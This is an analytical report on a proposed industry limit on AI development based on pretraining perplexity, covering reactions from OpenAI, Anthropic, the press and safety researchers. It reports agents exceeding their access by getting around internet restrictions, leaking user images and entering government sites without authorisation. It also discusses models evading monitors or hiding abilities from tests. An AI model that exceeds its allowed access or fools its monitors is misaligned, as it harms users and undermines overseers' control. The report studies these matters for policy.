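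| OpenAI's monitoring study | 12 | Cited it in the essay | No claim that it set the date |
| California's suit | 6 | No stated link | No claim of a link |
| Anthropic's first day of trading | 3 | No stated link | No claim of a link |
| Release of the Riemann proof | 2 | Later cited AI's progress in mathematics generally | Kahn: the essay was partly a response |

### Whether the Riemann proof prompted the essay

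Only Kahn directly reported a cause. He wrote that Pachocki produced the post over the weekend and "at least partly in response to the Riemann Hypothesis news", but he didn't attribute this to Pachocki, anyone else at OpenAI or an unnamed source. Just before that, he described how METR's report and then the proof had frightened researchers, and how calls for a slowdown were growing more urgent in response. Kahn edits *Fortune*'s AI coverage and could well have heard about the essay's origins from someone who knew, but he could also have inferred the cause from the order of events.

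The proof may have prompted the essay. Alpöge had released the proof on Friday, and Pachocki could have written the essay in a weekend, since it is short and OpenAI had been collecting the scores for years. He also used progress in mathematics to explain what might happen to pretraining.

But the mathematics in the essay didn't have to come from Anthropic. An OpenAI model produced the results that Pachocki associated with a loss of 0.76, and OpenAI had announced hundreds of theorems in early October, so he could have made the same comparison with mathematics a month before Alpöge's announcement. His remarks in December, as Faisal reports them, were about the whole year's advances.

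The Sunday publication is also weaker evidence of haste than it seems. *An Alien Mind* also came out on a Sunday, and nobody has suggested that he wrote it over a weekend in response to the news. OpenAI had been releasing research data all month, including the monitoring study on 10 November and the update on its agents on 18 November, and the essay could have been the next release. Tenobrus, a commentator on X whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked on how much data the company had recently published.

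Pachocki also said that publication required "consideration". OpenAI was giving its rivals a score for each of 13 models, one of them unreleased. It seems more likely that the discussion had begun before Friday, although a company could approve such a disclosure in two days if its chief executive was keen, as Altman plainly was. If it had begun earlier, the proof may have led OpenAI to publish sooner, or Pachocki to sharpen what he had already written about 2027, rather than prompting him to write the essay. That is conjecture, but it is the version of Kahn's claim that best fits the rest of the evidence.

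### METR's report, the lawsuits and the listing

METR's report is a more natural prompt for the essay than a theorem about prime numbers, because the report concerned AI research. Seventeen days was also enough time to write a response and clear it for publication. But Kahn linked only the proof to the essay, and linked the report to the general alarm. Pachocki didn't mention METR when he explained why he was publishing the figures.

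Pachocki needed METR's report less than an outsider would. METR had to estimate Anthropic's acceleration from benchmark scores, but Pachocki could see the losses of OpenAI's own models falling and its agents completing more tasks. He would have known from these results that progress was speeding up at OpenAI well before METR published anything about another company.

Another possible connection is that OpenAI saw a chance to look more open than Anthropic, which had just redacted much of METR's best evidence. OpenAI released a kind of figure that labs usually keep private, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked Pachocki for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" Nathan Calvin, in another post Mowshowitz reproduces, suspected that the unredacted report contained equivalent scores for Anthropic's models, though he said he had no private information. Nobody has produced evidence that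 OpenAI intended the comparison, and readers would have made it either way.

No evidence connects the essay with California's suit, which had accused OpenAI six days earlier of testing models recklessly. If OpenAI meant the essay to make it look responsible, the content was an odd legal strategy. Pachocki predicted that the main methods of auditing models would get worse and that models would become more aware of when they were being tested, which a lawyer defending the company's monitoring would hardly have wanted him to say. The suit and the essay have a common cause in the Hugging Face attack, which Pachocki had discussed at length in September, and that is enough to explain why they cover some of the same ground. The nonprofits' suit of 12 November has no evident link to the essay either.

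Anthropic's listing is the weakest explanation for the timing. The essay came out after Anthropic had priced and sold its shares, too late to reduce what the company raised, and on a day when the stock market was closed. Neither Pachocki's explanation nor Kahn's account of the essay gives the listing as a reason.

A broader commercial motive is harder to dismiss. According to Faisal, *MIT Technology Review* cautioned that when a trillion-dollar company warns that its technology is dangerously powerful, the warning can double as marketing. OpenAI's chart could have served that purpose, because the steep fall that might worry a regulator would also show investors that the company's models were improving quickly. But OpenAI had been raising money privately for weeks and would have benefited from good news on any of those days, so this motive, even if real, does little to explain the date.

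## How the press and independent researchers received the call

Most news reports on Pachocki's essay presented it as a sign of growing worry about AI, and only Kahn linked it to particular events that month. Independent researchers focused more on the proposal. Many were glad to have OpenAI's figures, but they disagreed about whether a limit based on them would slow AI development much.

### News coverage from 22 to 24 November

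TechCrunch covered the essay on the Sunday it appeared, and the news agencies followed by Monday morning. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) led with the proposed limits and Altman's support for them. The only background it gave was general concern, inside and outside the industry, about the risks of AI's growing capabilities, and it named none of the month's other events.

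Stanciuc, writing for The Next Web, called it a "nervous moment for the industry" and thought the worry had spread well beyond the labs. Stanciuc also cited Altman's remarks at Dreamforce and Pachocki's September essay to show that OpenAI's leaders had been making similar arguments for months.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported that the limits could be based "partly" on perplexity. This was closer to what Pachocki wrote than the Reuters headline, which tied the limits to a single metric. The difference matters because several of the researchers' objections apply mainly to a limit that uses perplexity alone. Both agencies highlighted Pachocki's warning about 2027, and Reuters added his point that advances in training could outpace advances in monitoring and safety.

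Of the early reports, the one on the German site KIberblick gave the most useful background. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) presented the essay as an answer to how to measure the pace that Amodei wanted labs to reduce, a question he had left open in September. It also explained that the metric is unrelated to the AI search service called Perplexity. This clarification was useful because the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 filed its copy of the Reuters story under the topic "Perplexity AI".

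Kahn wrote about the call in *Fortune*'s AI newsletter on Tuesday evening, but treated Nvidia's decision to rehire Jensen Huang as chief executive as the week's biggest news, and called Anthropic's listing the other big story. He wrote that behind this "boardroom and stock market drama", "a quieter sense of panic" had taken hold among AI researchers and safety experts. He attributed the panic to METR's report and then the Riemann proof, and described the essay as at least partly a response to the proof.

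Kahn had two days to write about a week of news, while the agencies had a few hours, which probably explains much of the difference between their accounts. A weekly newsletter also gives its writer a reason to look for connections between events. This helps readers but can make a sequence of events look like cause and effect.

California had sued OpenAI on 16 November, as Boone reported at the time, but no named commentator seems to have argued that the suit led to the call. The coverage also mentioned Anthropic's listing alongside the call without arguing that the two were linked. The lack of such arguments is only weak evidence that no link existed, because reporters who file a story within hours rarely have time to find out why a company published something.

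### Praise for the figures, and the comparison with Anthropic

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that she was "very glad" OpenAI had published its losses and hoped other companies would do the same. In her post, which Mowshowitz reproduces, she called perplexity a natural metric to track and base limits on in many possible pacing schemes. Two days later, she and Denain published their analysis of the figures.

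Tenobrus, who had praised OpenAI's recent releases of data, works at METR. Mowshowitz at first credited METR with confirming that the disclosure had a real downside for OpenAI. A corrected copy of Mowshowitz's post instead credits Tenobrus, "speaking personally", so the praise was not an official METR statement.

Tenobrus was less sure that perplexity was the right metric for pacing, but preferred it to computing power alone because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using computing power more efficiently. If a rule capped the computing power in a training run, a lab with better methods could still train a much stronger model. A limit on perplexity would account for that improvement.

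Daniel Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for sharing more than Anthropic had, and his audience was already annoyed with Anthropic. Kahn reported that safety experts were "roundly critical" of the restrictions on METR, and that the AI safety community increasingly saw the company as reckless. Nathan Calvin suspected that the unredacted METR report contained Anthropic's equivalent scores, because anyone studying whether Anthropic's progress had sped up would naturally look at them. If he was right, OpenAI had volunteered the kind of number that Anthropic had just removed from the report.

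The comparison is somewhat generous to OpenAI, though. Anthropic let outsiders work inside the company for eleven weeks and publish a judgement that it didn't control. OpenAI chose which figures to release and measured them itself, on code that nobody else can see. Outsiders could do more with OpenAI's chart because it had numbers they could analyse, but they had less assurance that anyone independent had examined the data behind it.

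Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic, Google and every other lab near the frontier to publish their scores too. He didn't mind if the scores weren't comparable between companies at first, because he thought the changes in each company's own models over time mattered most. If Anthropic thought perplexity was a poor metric, he wrote, it should explain why. The company had said it preferred tests of capability but hadn't named one.

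His complaint was fair, because none of the three public measurements Anthropic had proposed in September shows how capable a model is. Kaplan, who called OpenAI's disclosure valuable, gave Anthropic's answer four days after Mowshowitz's post.

### Doubts about the curve

Toby Ord said that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement. If he was right, Cotra and Denain's estimate of the acceleration and Pachocki's prediction of new abilities would both be less reliable.

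A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens could have distorted the older part of the curve. Ord also said the newest part could be affected because OpenAI measured the losses on code, and labs have been training their models with more emphasis on code. A model that has seen more code will predict code better even if it has improved very little at predicting anything else, so its loss on OpenAI's chart would fall faster than its general ability rose.

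In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov of the research group Aether checked whether the choice of text mattered for models that anyone can download. Ivanov measured the losses of 19 such models on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection. All the text was written after the models' training data ended, so none of them could have memorised it. The scores on the three collections correlated strongly, and Ivanov's main result changed little whichever one he used.

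This makes Ord's second concern look fairly minor for those models, but it is less reassuring about OpenAI's chart. Each of Ivanov's three collections combined three datasets, and the correlations between individual datasets were not always as strong. OpenAI's test is one small dataset from one company's codebase, so it is more exposed to this kind of distortion than Ivanov's collections.

OpenAI could easily test the concern by publishing the same models' losses on news reports, fiction and scientific papers. If those losses also began to fall much faster in early 2026, the emphasis on code could not be the main explanation. If only the loss on code began to fall much faster, Pachocki would have a much weaker case for treating the curve as a measure of general intelligence.

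### Comparing labs that use different tokens

Davidmanheim's point that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word could matter a great deal to a limit on loss per token. Suppose that two labs test their models on the same 4,000-character text, and both models predict it equally well, with a total loss of 760 each. If the first lab's model splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the second's splits it into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.76 and about 0.58.

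| | First lab | Second lab |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on the text | 760 | 760 |
| Number of tokens | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Loss per token | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | 2.14 | 1.79 |
| Loss per character | 0.19 | 0.19 |

If the labs had agreed on a loss limit of 0.70 per token, the first could keep training better models, while the second would already have broken the agreement. Yet neither model has reached the level that 0.70 represents for the first lab, because a loss of 0.70 over 1,000 tokens totals 700, which the second lab would record as 0.54 per token.

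Dividing by characters removes the discrepancy, as the last row shows. Labs could also divide by bytes, the units in which computers store text. For English and most code, the two methods give nearly the same answer because a letter usually takes one byte. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so labs would have to choose one method before comparing scores on text in several languages.

The shared test text would also have to be new or secret so that labs couldn't train on it. Ivanov's study shows that the technical part is manageable, since he compared models from different developers using a loss that didn't depend on how they split text. He could run those models himself, but with closed models, someone would have to take the test into each lab or trust the lab to run it honestly.

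Three OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that adjusting for tokens wasn't hard, and they were right. He accepted that Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" left room for an adjustment. But he argued that a company acting in good faith would not propose a measure that favours it and leave its rivals to explain why it needs changing. He also noticed that accounts on X sympathetic to OpenAI had been very quick to defend the proposal.

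This complaint seems a little harsh. OpenAI published the losses in the form it had recorded them in for years, and Pachocki left the level of any limit open. The complaint would be much stronger if OpenAI later proposed a specific number per token.

### The AI Futures Project's analysis of 2 December

The AI Futures Project had called for an industry-wide pause twelve days before the essay, so its members had a strong interest in whether Pachocki's idea would work. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examined a simple version of the idea, in which labs would not train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing AI development.

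#### Gaming the measure

Their first worry was that a lab could give a model a worse perplexity than its abilities would suggest. They gave the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Whenever the test text contained a Z, the model would give the correct token zero probability. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model's average loss and perplexity would be infinite. The model could still be extremely capable, yet it would satisfy any limit the labs agreed on.

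Everyone would notice a trick that crude, but a lab could do something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.66, and the lab trains it to be badly wrong about one token in every hundred, giving the right answer a chance of only about 1 in 22,000. Each of those tokens then has a loss of 10, which raises the model's average to about 0.75. The model would then comply with a rule against losses below 0.70. If the lab chose tokens that hardly matter for useful work, the model would remain almost as capable.

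Researchers often describe this kind of problem with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought perplexity was very vulnerable to it. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but thought most other plausible metrics would be easier to game. Larsen and colleagues also preferred perplexity to a promise to write a convincing safety case, because perplexity is at least a concrete number.

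It may also be hard to say what counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues considered a company that switches from training its models only to predict the next token to training them to predict several tokens at once or fill in gaps in text. The change could raise the perplexity score, but the company might have made it to get better models. A lab could also add training data that happens to worsen the score in a way that is hard to reverse. An outsider who saw only the score couldn't tell these cases from deliberate evasion of the limit.

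#### A third-party judge

Larsen and colleagues therefore thought that the limit would depend either on the companies' good faith or on competent technical auditors. The auditors would read a lab's pretraining code and datasets, and might also train the model a little further to bring out any abilities the lab had hidden. The group supported the proposal on the assumption that a reasonable third party would judge compliance, and they noted that Pachocki hadn't named one.

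This would require much more access than one might expect from Pachocki's single published number. Pretraining methods are among a lab's most valuable secrets. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that a lab can show an auditor sensitive material without making it public, but in that case Anthropic decided what the public would learn. An auditor who found that a lab had broken a shared limit would need the right to tell the other labs, because otherwise they would have no reason to keep to the limit themselves.

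#### Progress that builds up behind a limit

Under a limit on perplexity, labs could still discover how to train better pretrained models, even though they couldn't train them. Larsen and colleagues called the unused discoveries an "overhang". If labs stopped at a loss of 0.70 for a year and found methods that would lower it by 0.10, the next model could go straight to 0.60 when the limit ended. That step would be larger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and researchers would have had no chance to study a model in between.

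Pachocki's plan for successive limits would help with this, because a second limit at 0.66, say, would stop the labs partway, but only if they kept to the agreement. A lab that broke it could use all the methods it had saved up at once, and so could a competitor that stole them or learned of them through a leak. Stein-Perlman was particularly worried about theft by China, and thought it would probably end the slowdown suddenly. He also doubted that researchers would soon find strong evidence that it was safe to resume, even if it was safe.

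Nearly every way of slowing AI leaves an overhang, something unused that labs could later exploit. Labs that moved computing power away from capabilities research could move it back, and labs that had to wait before releasing models would accumulate unreleased ones. Larsen and colleagues argued that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good. In some cases that faster progress would never come, because the limits would last or the labs would lift them gradually.

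Stein-Perlman's first choice, a cap on computing power, could reduce the overhang if it covered all of a lab's research as well as its training runs. Labs need computing power to test new methods, so they would discover them more slowly. This also partly answers Tenobrus's objection to relying on computing power, because better methods can undermine a cap that limits only the size of a single training run.

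#### What labs could still improve

Pachocki's limit would leave labs free to improve their models through reinforcement learning, whose gains pretraining loss doesn't measure. Larsen and colleagues thought that further training might be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter systems despite the limit. They weren't sure, because nobody knows how far later training can go without better pretraining.

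Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. He used the 19 models in his sample, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

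If the same held for the frontier labs, two years under a limit would bring a gain of about 14 points instead of about 27. A limit on perplexity could then slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov thought this was better than nothing and might even be the right amount.

He cautioned that the result might not carry over, and a limit would change what labs do. They would put more money and computing power into reinforcement learning, which could raise the 52%. But they would also have no better pretrained models to build on, and the gains might shrink as they used up the potential of the existing ones. The data can't show which effect would be larger, because it comes from years when pretraining wasn't limited.

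The exception that Larsen and colleagues regarded as a weakness also has an advantage. Labs could use their progress in reinforcement learning as they made it, so less unused progress would build up than under a cap on all capabilities.

#### Why the group still supported it

Pachocki had acknowledged that labs' scores are hard to compare, which Larsen and colleagues thought a third party could fix fairly easily with a shared dataset. He had also acknowledged that a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, and that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Larsen and colleagues saw these as problems for deciding when to slow down, but they thought it was already time to do so. They considered alignment, security and society's preparations all inadequate for recursive self-improvement.

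They also valued the proposal as a start. Once labs had accepted any real standard, they could amend it as people found ways around it and add limits on other kinds of progress. A perplexity limit might crowd out better proposals if governments and companies felt they had done enough, but the group thought the benefit of having a standard most likely outweighed that risk.

Their support depends heavily on their forecasts. People who expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027 have good reason to accept an imperfect limit now, because they don't expect to have time to negotiate a better one. Someone who expects this to happen a decade later could agree with the whole analysis and still prefer to wait for a broader measure.

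Larsen and colleagues would have been much more enthusiastic about the proposal if it had also restricted the build-up of unused methods, and they published a version that would limit research into pretraining itself. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than a ceiling on loss, because an auditor can test a trained model, while a new training method may exist only as a few lines of code or an idea in a researcher's head.

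## How OpenAI and Anthropic followed up, 30 November to 4 December

Altman backed Pachocki's call the day it appeared. He wrote on X that agreeing to common limits would be "very wise" and would help keep AI safe and under control (Mowshowitz reproduces the post). He also thought a discussion of perplexity could further the goals of the White House accord, but he didn't name a level at which OpenAI would stop.

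Over the next two weeks Altman expanded on the idea, Amodei announced restrictions on Anthropic's own research, and Kaplan replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's loss curve. By 4 December both companies supported shared limits based on more than one measure, but they disagreed about how much weight to give perplexity and had still not agreed on any limit.

### OpenAI's essay of 30 November

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that it came out a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and Brockman wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety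 techniques improved and people became more capable. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, under the proposal, labs would agree on the limits and would have to put safeguards in place before each increase.

Pachocki wanted labs to wait until they could monitor their models better, so a good enough monitoring tool would let them continue. Altman and Brockman went further, arguing that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding. On that view, solving alignment wouldn't be enough to remove the limit.

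In the short run, though, their version could be looser. Pachocki was worried about models with losses of 0.68 to 0.70, which OpenAI might reach within months. A limit on how far superintelligence may surpass people could let labs pass through that range. OpenAI's chart also compares models only with one another, so perplexity on that chart can't show how far ahead of people a model is.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying a TechCrunch report, found OpenAI's plan less detailed than Anthropic's and noted that it gave governments no role (*Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”*, 2026). According to the article, Altman and Brockman wanted common standards partly so that cautious companies wouldn't be at a disadvantage. But unenforced standards would give those companies little protection, and an agreement without a law behind it would leave the antitrust problem unsolved.

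#### The September pause

Altman and Brockman pointed to OpenAI's own conduct as evidence that it took safety seriously. They wrote that in September the company had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. California's complaint also describes a pause in training those models, from 25 September to 1 October. It seems very likely that this was the same pause, in which case it lasted about six days.

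The September pause was OpenAI's second in two months. In August the company said it had stopped some aspects of training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). 凤凰网 reports that the September pause also followed a series of incidents. In one, an agent on a search task got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and reached a public chatbot service, which led to a leak of users' images. In others, agents accessed government websites without authorisation.

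These pauses show that OpenAI was willing to stop work after something had gone wrong. Pachocki was asking for the harder step of stopping at an agreed point even if nothing had gone wrong. The essay doesn't commit OpenAI to doing that at any particular level or date, and it adds little to Pachocki's September promise that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own "as needed".

### Amodei's second essay

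Amodei's essay of the same day was much more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a possible US law on frontier AI with five elements:

- requirements to assess risks;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- pacing the frontier of AI.

He still opposed stopping or pausing AI development. He thought a pause was infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he believed it was possible to build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. But he was convinced the industry had to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period.

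Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also thought a company that complied with the law should remain liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with both positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. These positions would still allow suits like California's against OpenAI, and they were not obviously convenient for Anthropic, which the four nonprofits had sued eighteen days earlier.

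#### How the speed limit works

Under the speed limit, a lab that finishes training a model that advances the frontier must wait before using it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei proposed a wait of more than 60 days for the law, and Reuters gave the range as 60 to 90, according to Parekh. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version immediately, as an experiment.

Amodei acknowledged that 14 days was short. He argued that it would still prevent the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which each new model immediately starts work on the next, and would give people more time to study a model first. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thought 14 days would be effective against that loop.

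The faster the loop already is, the more the wait slows a lab. If the wait is added to the number of days a model has to work before its successor is ready, the number of generations in a year is 365 divided by the total.

| Days of work needed for each new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.1 a year | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 26 | 13 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
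| 1 | 365 | 24 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

At 90 days per model, Anthropic's 14-day wait would hardly be noticeable. If AI systems could build a successor in a day, the same wait would cut the number of generations by more than 90 per cent, to 24 a year, but that would still be far too many for people to study properly. The 60-day version would allow about six. So the rule works better as a guard against runaway development in the future than as a way to slow the progress METR measured.

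In practice the delay would probably be smaller than this, because Anthropic could keep using its previous model for research during the wait, and that model might be nearly as useful. Labs would also need to agree on who decides whether a model advances the frontier and on what counts as the end of training, since a partly trained model can already be capable.

On the other hand, the wording allows Anthropic to use a new model for safety research from the first day. If it does, safety researchers will get the best model two weeks before capabilities researchers do. That would modestly offset AI's tendency to speed up capabilities research before safety research.

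#### The delayed training run

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Landymore, Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said no specific security incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic's six-week delay is seven times as long as OpenAI's September pause, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI interrupted work that was under way, while Anthropic postponed work it hadn't started. Anthropic's researchers could use the extra weeks to find better training methods. The model might then arrive less than six weeks late, or arrive late but stronger.

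Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before, but Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought, and they may have judged that the restrictions wouldn't cost much.

#### Critics who wanted more

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, drew the same conclusion and was appalled by it. He had compared Amodei's September plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe choice was to stop. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of recursive self-improvement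 from extremely dangerous AI. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and six waits of 60 days would add almost a year. Amodei had said in September that alignment researchers could make good use of about that much time.

The AI Futures Project called the essay a step in the right direction, but objected to how little Amodei wrote about international coordination. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. The group wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then try to negotiate a deal. If China was determined to race, it thought the US should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

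This disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is. If an extra year or two would be enough, as Amodei hoped, American companies might be able to take that time without China's agreement, but they couldn't take a decade without it.

Amodei's plan is also only a partial answer to Pachocki. None of its five elements is a ceiling on perplexity, and a lab could obey the speed limit and still pass through the 0.68 to 0.70 range as soon as it was able to. The last element, pacing the frontier, comes closest to Pachocki's subject, and any version of it needs a way to measure how capable models are. Kaplan took up the question of measurement four days later.

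### Kaplan's reply of 4 December

Kaplan called Pachocki's essay a valuable contribution and responded "in kind" with Anthropic's own pretraining losses. They run from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The lowest loss is from the most capable system Anthropic uses internally, which was unreleased. Mowshowitz had asked for this disclosure on 30 November, and Reece thought Altman and Brockman clearly wanted it too.

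#### Why the two curves can't be laid on top of each other

Each company measures loss on its own code and in its own units, so a lower figure for one company's model doesn't mean the model is better. Kaplan said only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

Splitting the same text into more tokens would have changed OpenAI's loss figures but not the shape of the curve. Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham found that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. If OpenAI had used 1.3 times as many tokens, every loss per token would have been divided by 1.3, and the two rates would have been about 0.017 and 0.120. The second rate would still have been about seven times the first, and the bend would have come in the same month.

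Different test texts make the curves harder to compare, because a model may improve faster on one kind of code than on another. Outsiders can still reasonably ask whether Anthropic's curve also bends, by what factor, and when. If the two companies' curves bend similarly despite different test sets and ways of splitting text, OpenAI's bend is less likely to be the result of a measurement fault.

#### Same loss, very different models

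Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objected to using it as the basis for a limit, and his first reason was that it doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. He used OpenAI's own models to make the point, pairing their losses with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's index of capability. These are the figures as Faisal and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) give them:

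| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. At the pace implied for Anthropic before October 2025, about 15 points a year, a 22-point gain would take roughly a year and a half.

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, but o3 beat it by 12 points. If the labs had agreed never to train a model with a loss below 0.89, OpenAI would have had to abandon GPT-4.5 but could still have built o3, the stronger model.

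Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model that predicts text very well will be fairly capable even with little further training, so a low loss is good evidence of at least a certain level of capability. A higher loss doesn't show that a model is weak, because the lab may have added a lot of capability through reinforcement learning. A safety limit needs an upper bound because it is meant to keep models from becoming too capable.

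Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. That is a gain of ten points in the eight months between the first release, in June 2024, and the last, in February 2025, or 15 points a year, which was about the company's normal pace at the time. A limit set just below the Sonnets' loss would therefore not have slowed that line of models. Ivanov's study of downloadable models had suggested that progress at a fixed loss would be about half as fast as usual.

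Kaplan's examples probably make a perplexity limit look weaker than it would be now. They come from the years when labs were first learning to train reasoning models, which brought large gains that might not be repeatable. OpenAI's pretraining was also improving slowly then, so a limit would have held back little. Pretraining has improved much faster since early 2026, so a limit would now remove a much larger source of progress.

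The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 also slightly favours Kaplan's side. OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length but didn't give GPT-4.5 the same training. With that training, GPT-4.5 might well have beaten o3, because it had the better foundation. A limit that stopped GPT-4.5 would also have prevented that stronger successor, which is what Pachocki wants a limit to do.

#### Moving the number, and moving the work

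Kaplan's second objection was that a lab's training setup or test format can change the loss without changing how capable the model is. Outside researchers had already made much the same point about tokens and gaming.

His third was that if a limit stopped labs from improving their pretrained models, they would spend the money and computing power on reinforcement learning instead. They might even choose smaller pretrained models and train them harder afterwards. Kaplan thought this could be less safe, and Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. Labs could also use the time to find better training methods for when the limit ended.

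Pachocki's own study of monitoring only partly supports the concern about reinforcement learning, because it also linked better pretraining to weaker monitoring. Both methods make models more capable, so a limit on one encourages labs to rely more on the other.

Such a shift would be acceptable if the route left open were the safer one, but Kaplan doubts that it is. The evidence doesn't settle the matter. Nobody has published a comparison of how easily two equally capable models can be monitored when one has strong pretraining and light reinforcement learning and the other has the reverse. OpenAI and Anthropic could both run that experiment, and the results would help decide what a limit should cover.

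#### Computing power is a poor substitute

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. His co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same that day. Outside estimates had been much higher. Kaplan wrote that better methods had contributed more than additional computing power.

This weakens the case for capping the computing power used in each training run, the most obvious alternative to a perplexity limit. Regulators who relied on outside estimates would have set the cap too high to affect these models.

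#### What Kaplan would measure

Kaplan proposed using several measures together. According to Faisal, there are three:

1. a score for the capability of the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index;
2. direct tests of whether a model can evade the monitors that check its behaviour;
3. a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Outside evaluators embedded in each lab would verify the results, including those for models that nobody else can use. Oaoage reports that Anthropic also planned to share data with OpenAI and others.

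Unlike a limit on loss, the first measure would have caught o3. It also fills the largest gap in Anthropic's September proposal, which had no measure of capability. The new list leaves out one of the September measurements, how labs divide their computing power.

A capability score depends on benchmarks that become less useful as models improve, which is largely why Pachocki preferred perplexity. A lab also gets the score only after reinforcement learning, when it has already built the model, whereas it can measure loss during pretraining and stop training early.

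The second measure is the closest to what Pachocki wanted, because he would let labs pass a limit once they had a good replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring. One way to judge a replacement would be to test whether models can get past the monitors. But a model that was good at evading monitors might also recognise the test and hide its ability.

The third is the hardest to measure, as METR's wide range for the speed-up at Anthropic had shown.

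Together, the measures would be harder to evade than any one alone. A lab that made its loss look worse would still have to explain a high capability score, and one that deliberately did badly on public benchmarks would still have evaluators watching how much its agents contributed. But each measure needs its own threshold, and competitors would have to agree on all of them.

### Where the two labs agree and differ

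Kaplan and Pachocki differ mostly in emphasis. Kaplan's criticisms apply most strongly to a limit on loss alone, which Pachocki hadn't proposed. Larsen and colleagues, who had examined that simple version two days earlier, also thought perplexity could be one component of a good system. Faisal's summary that Kaplan thought the brake "would not work" therefore overstates their disagreement.

The labs differ more on what to restrain and who should do it. Reece thought Amodei was mainly concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman were mainly concerned with how much smarter than people it becomes.

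| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main thing to limit | How capable models become | How quickly new models help to build the next ones |
| Preferred measure | Perplexity, with others | Capability, evasion of monitors and AI's effect on research |
| Who would set the rules | Agreement among developers | Federal law, with voluntary steps first |
| Restraint already shown | Pauses in August and September, after incidents | A six-week delay to pretraining and a 14-day wait |

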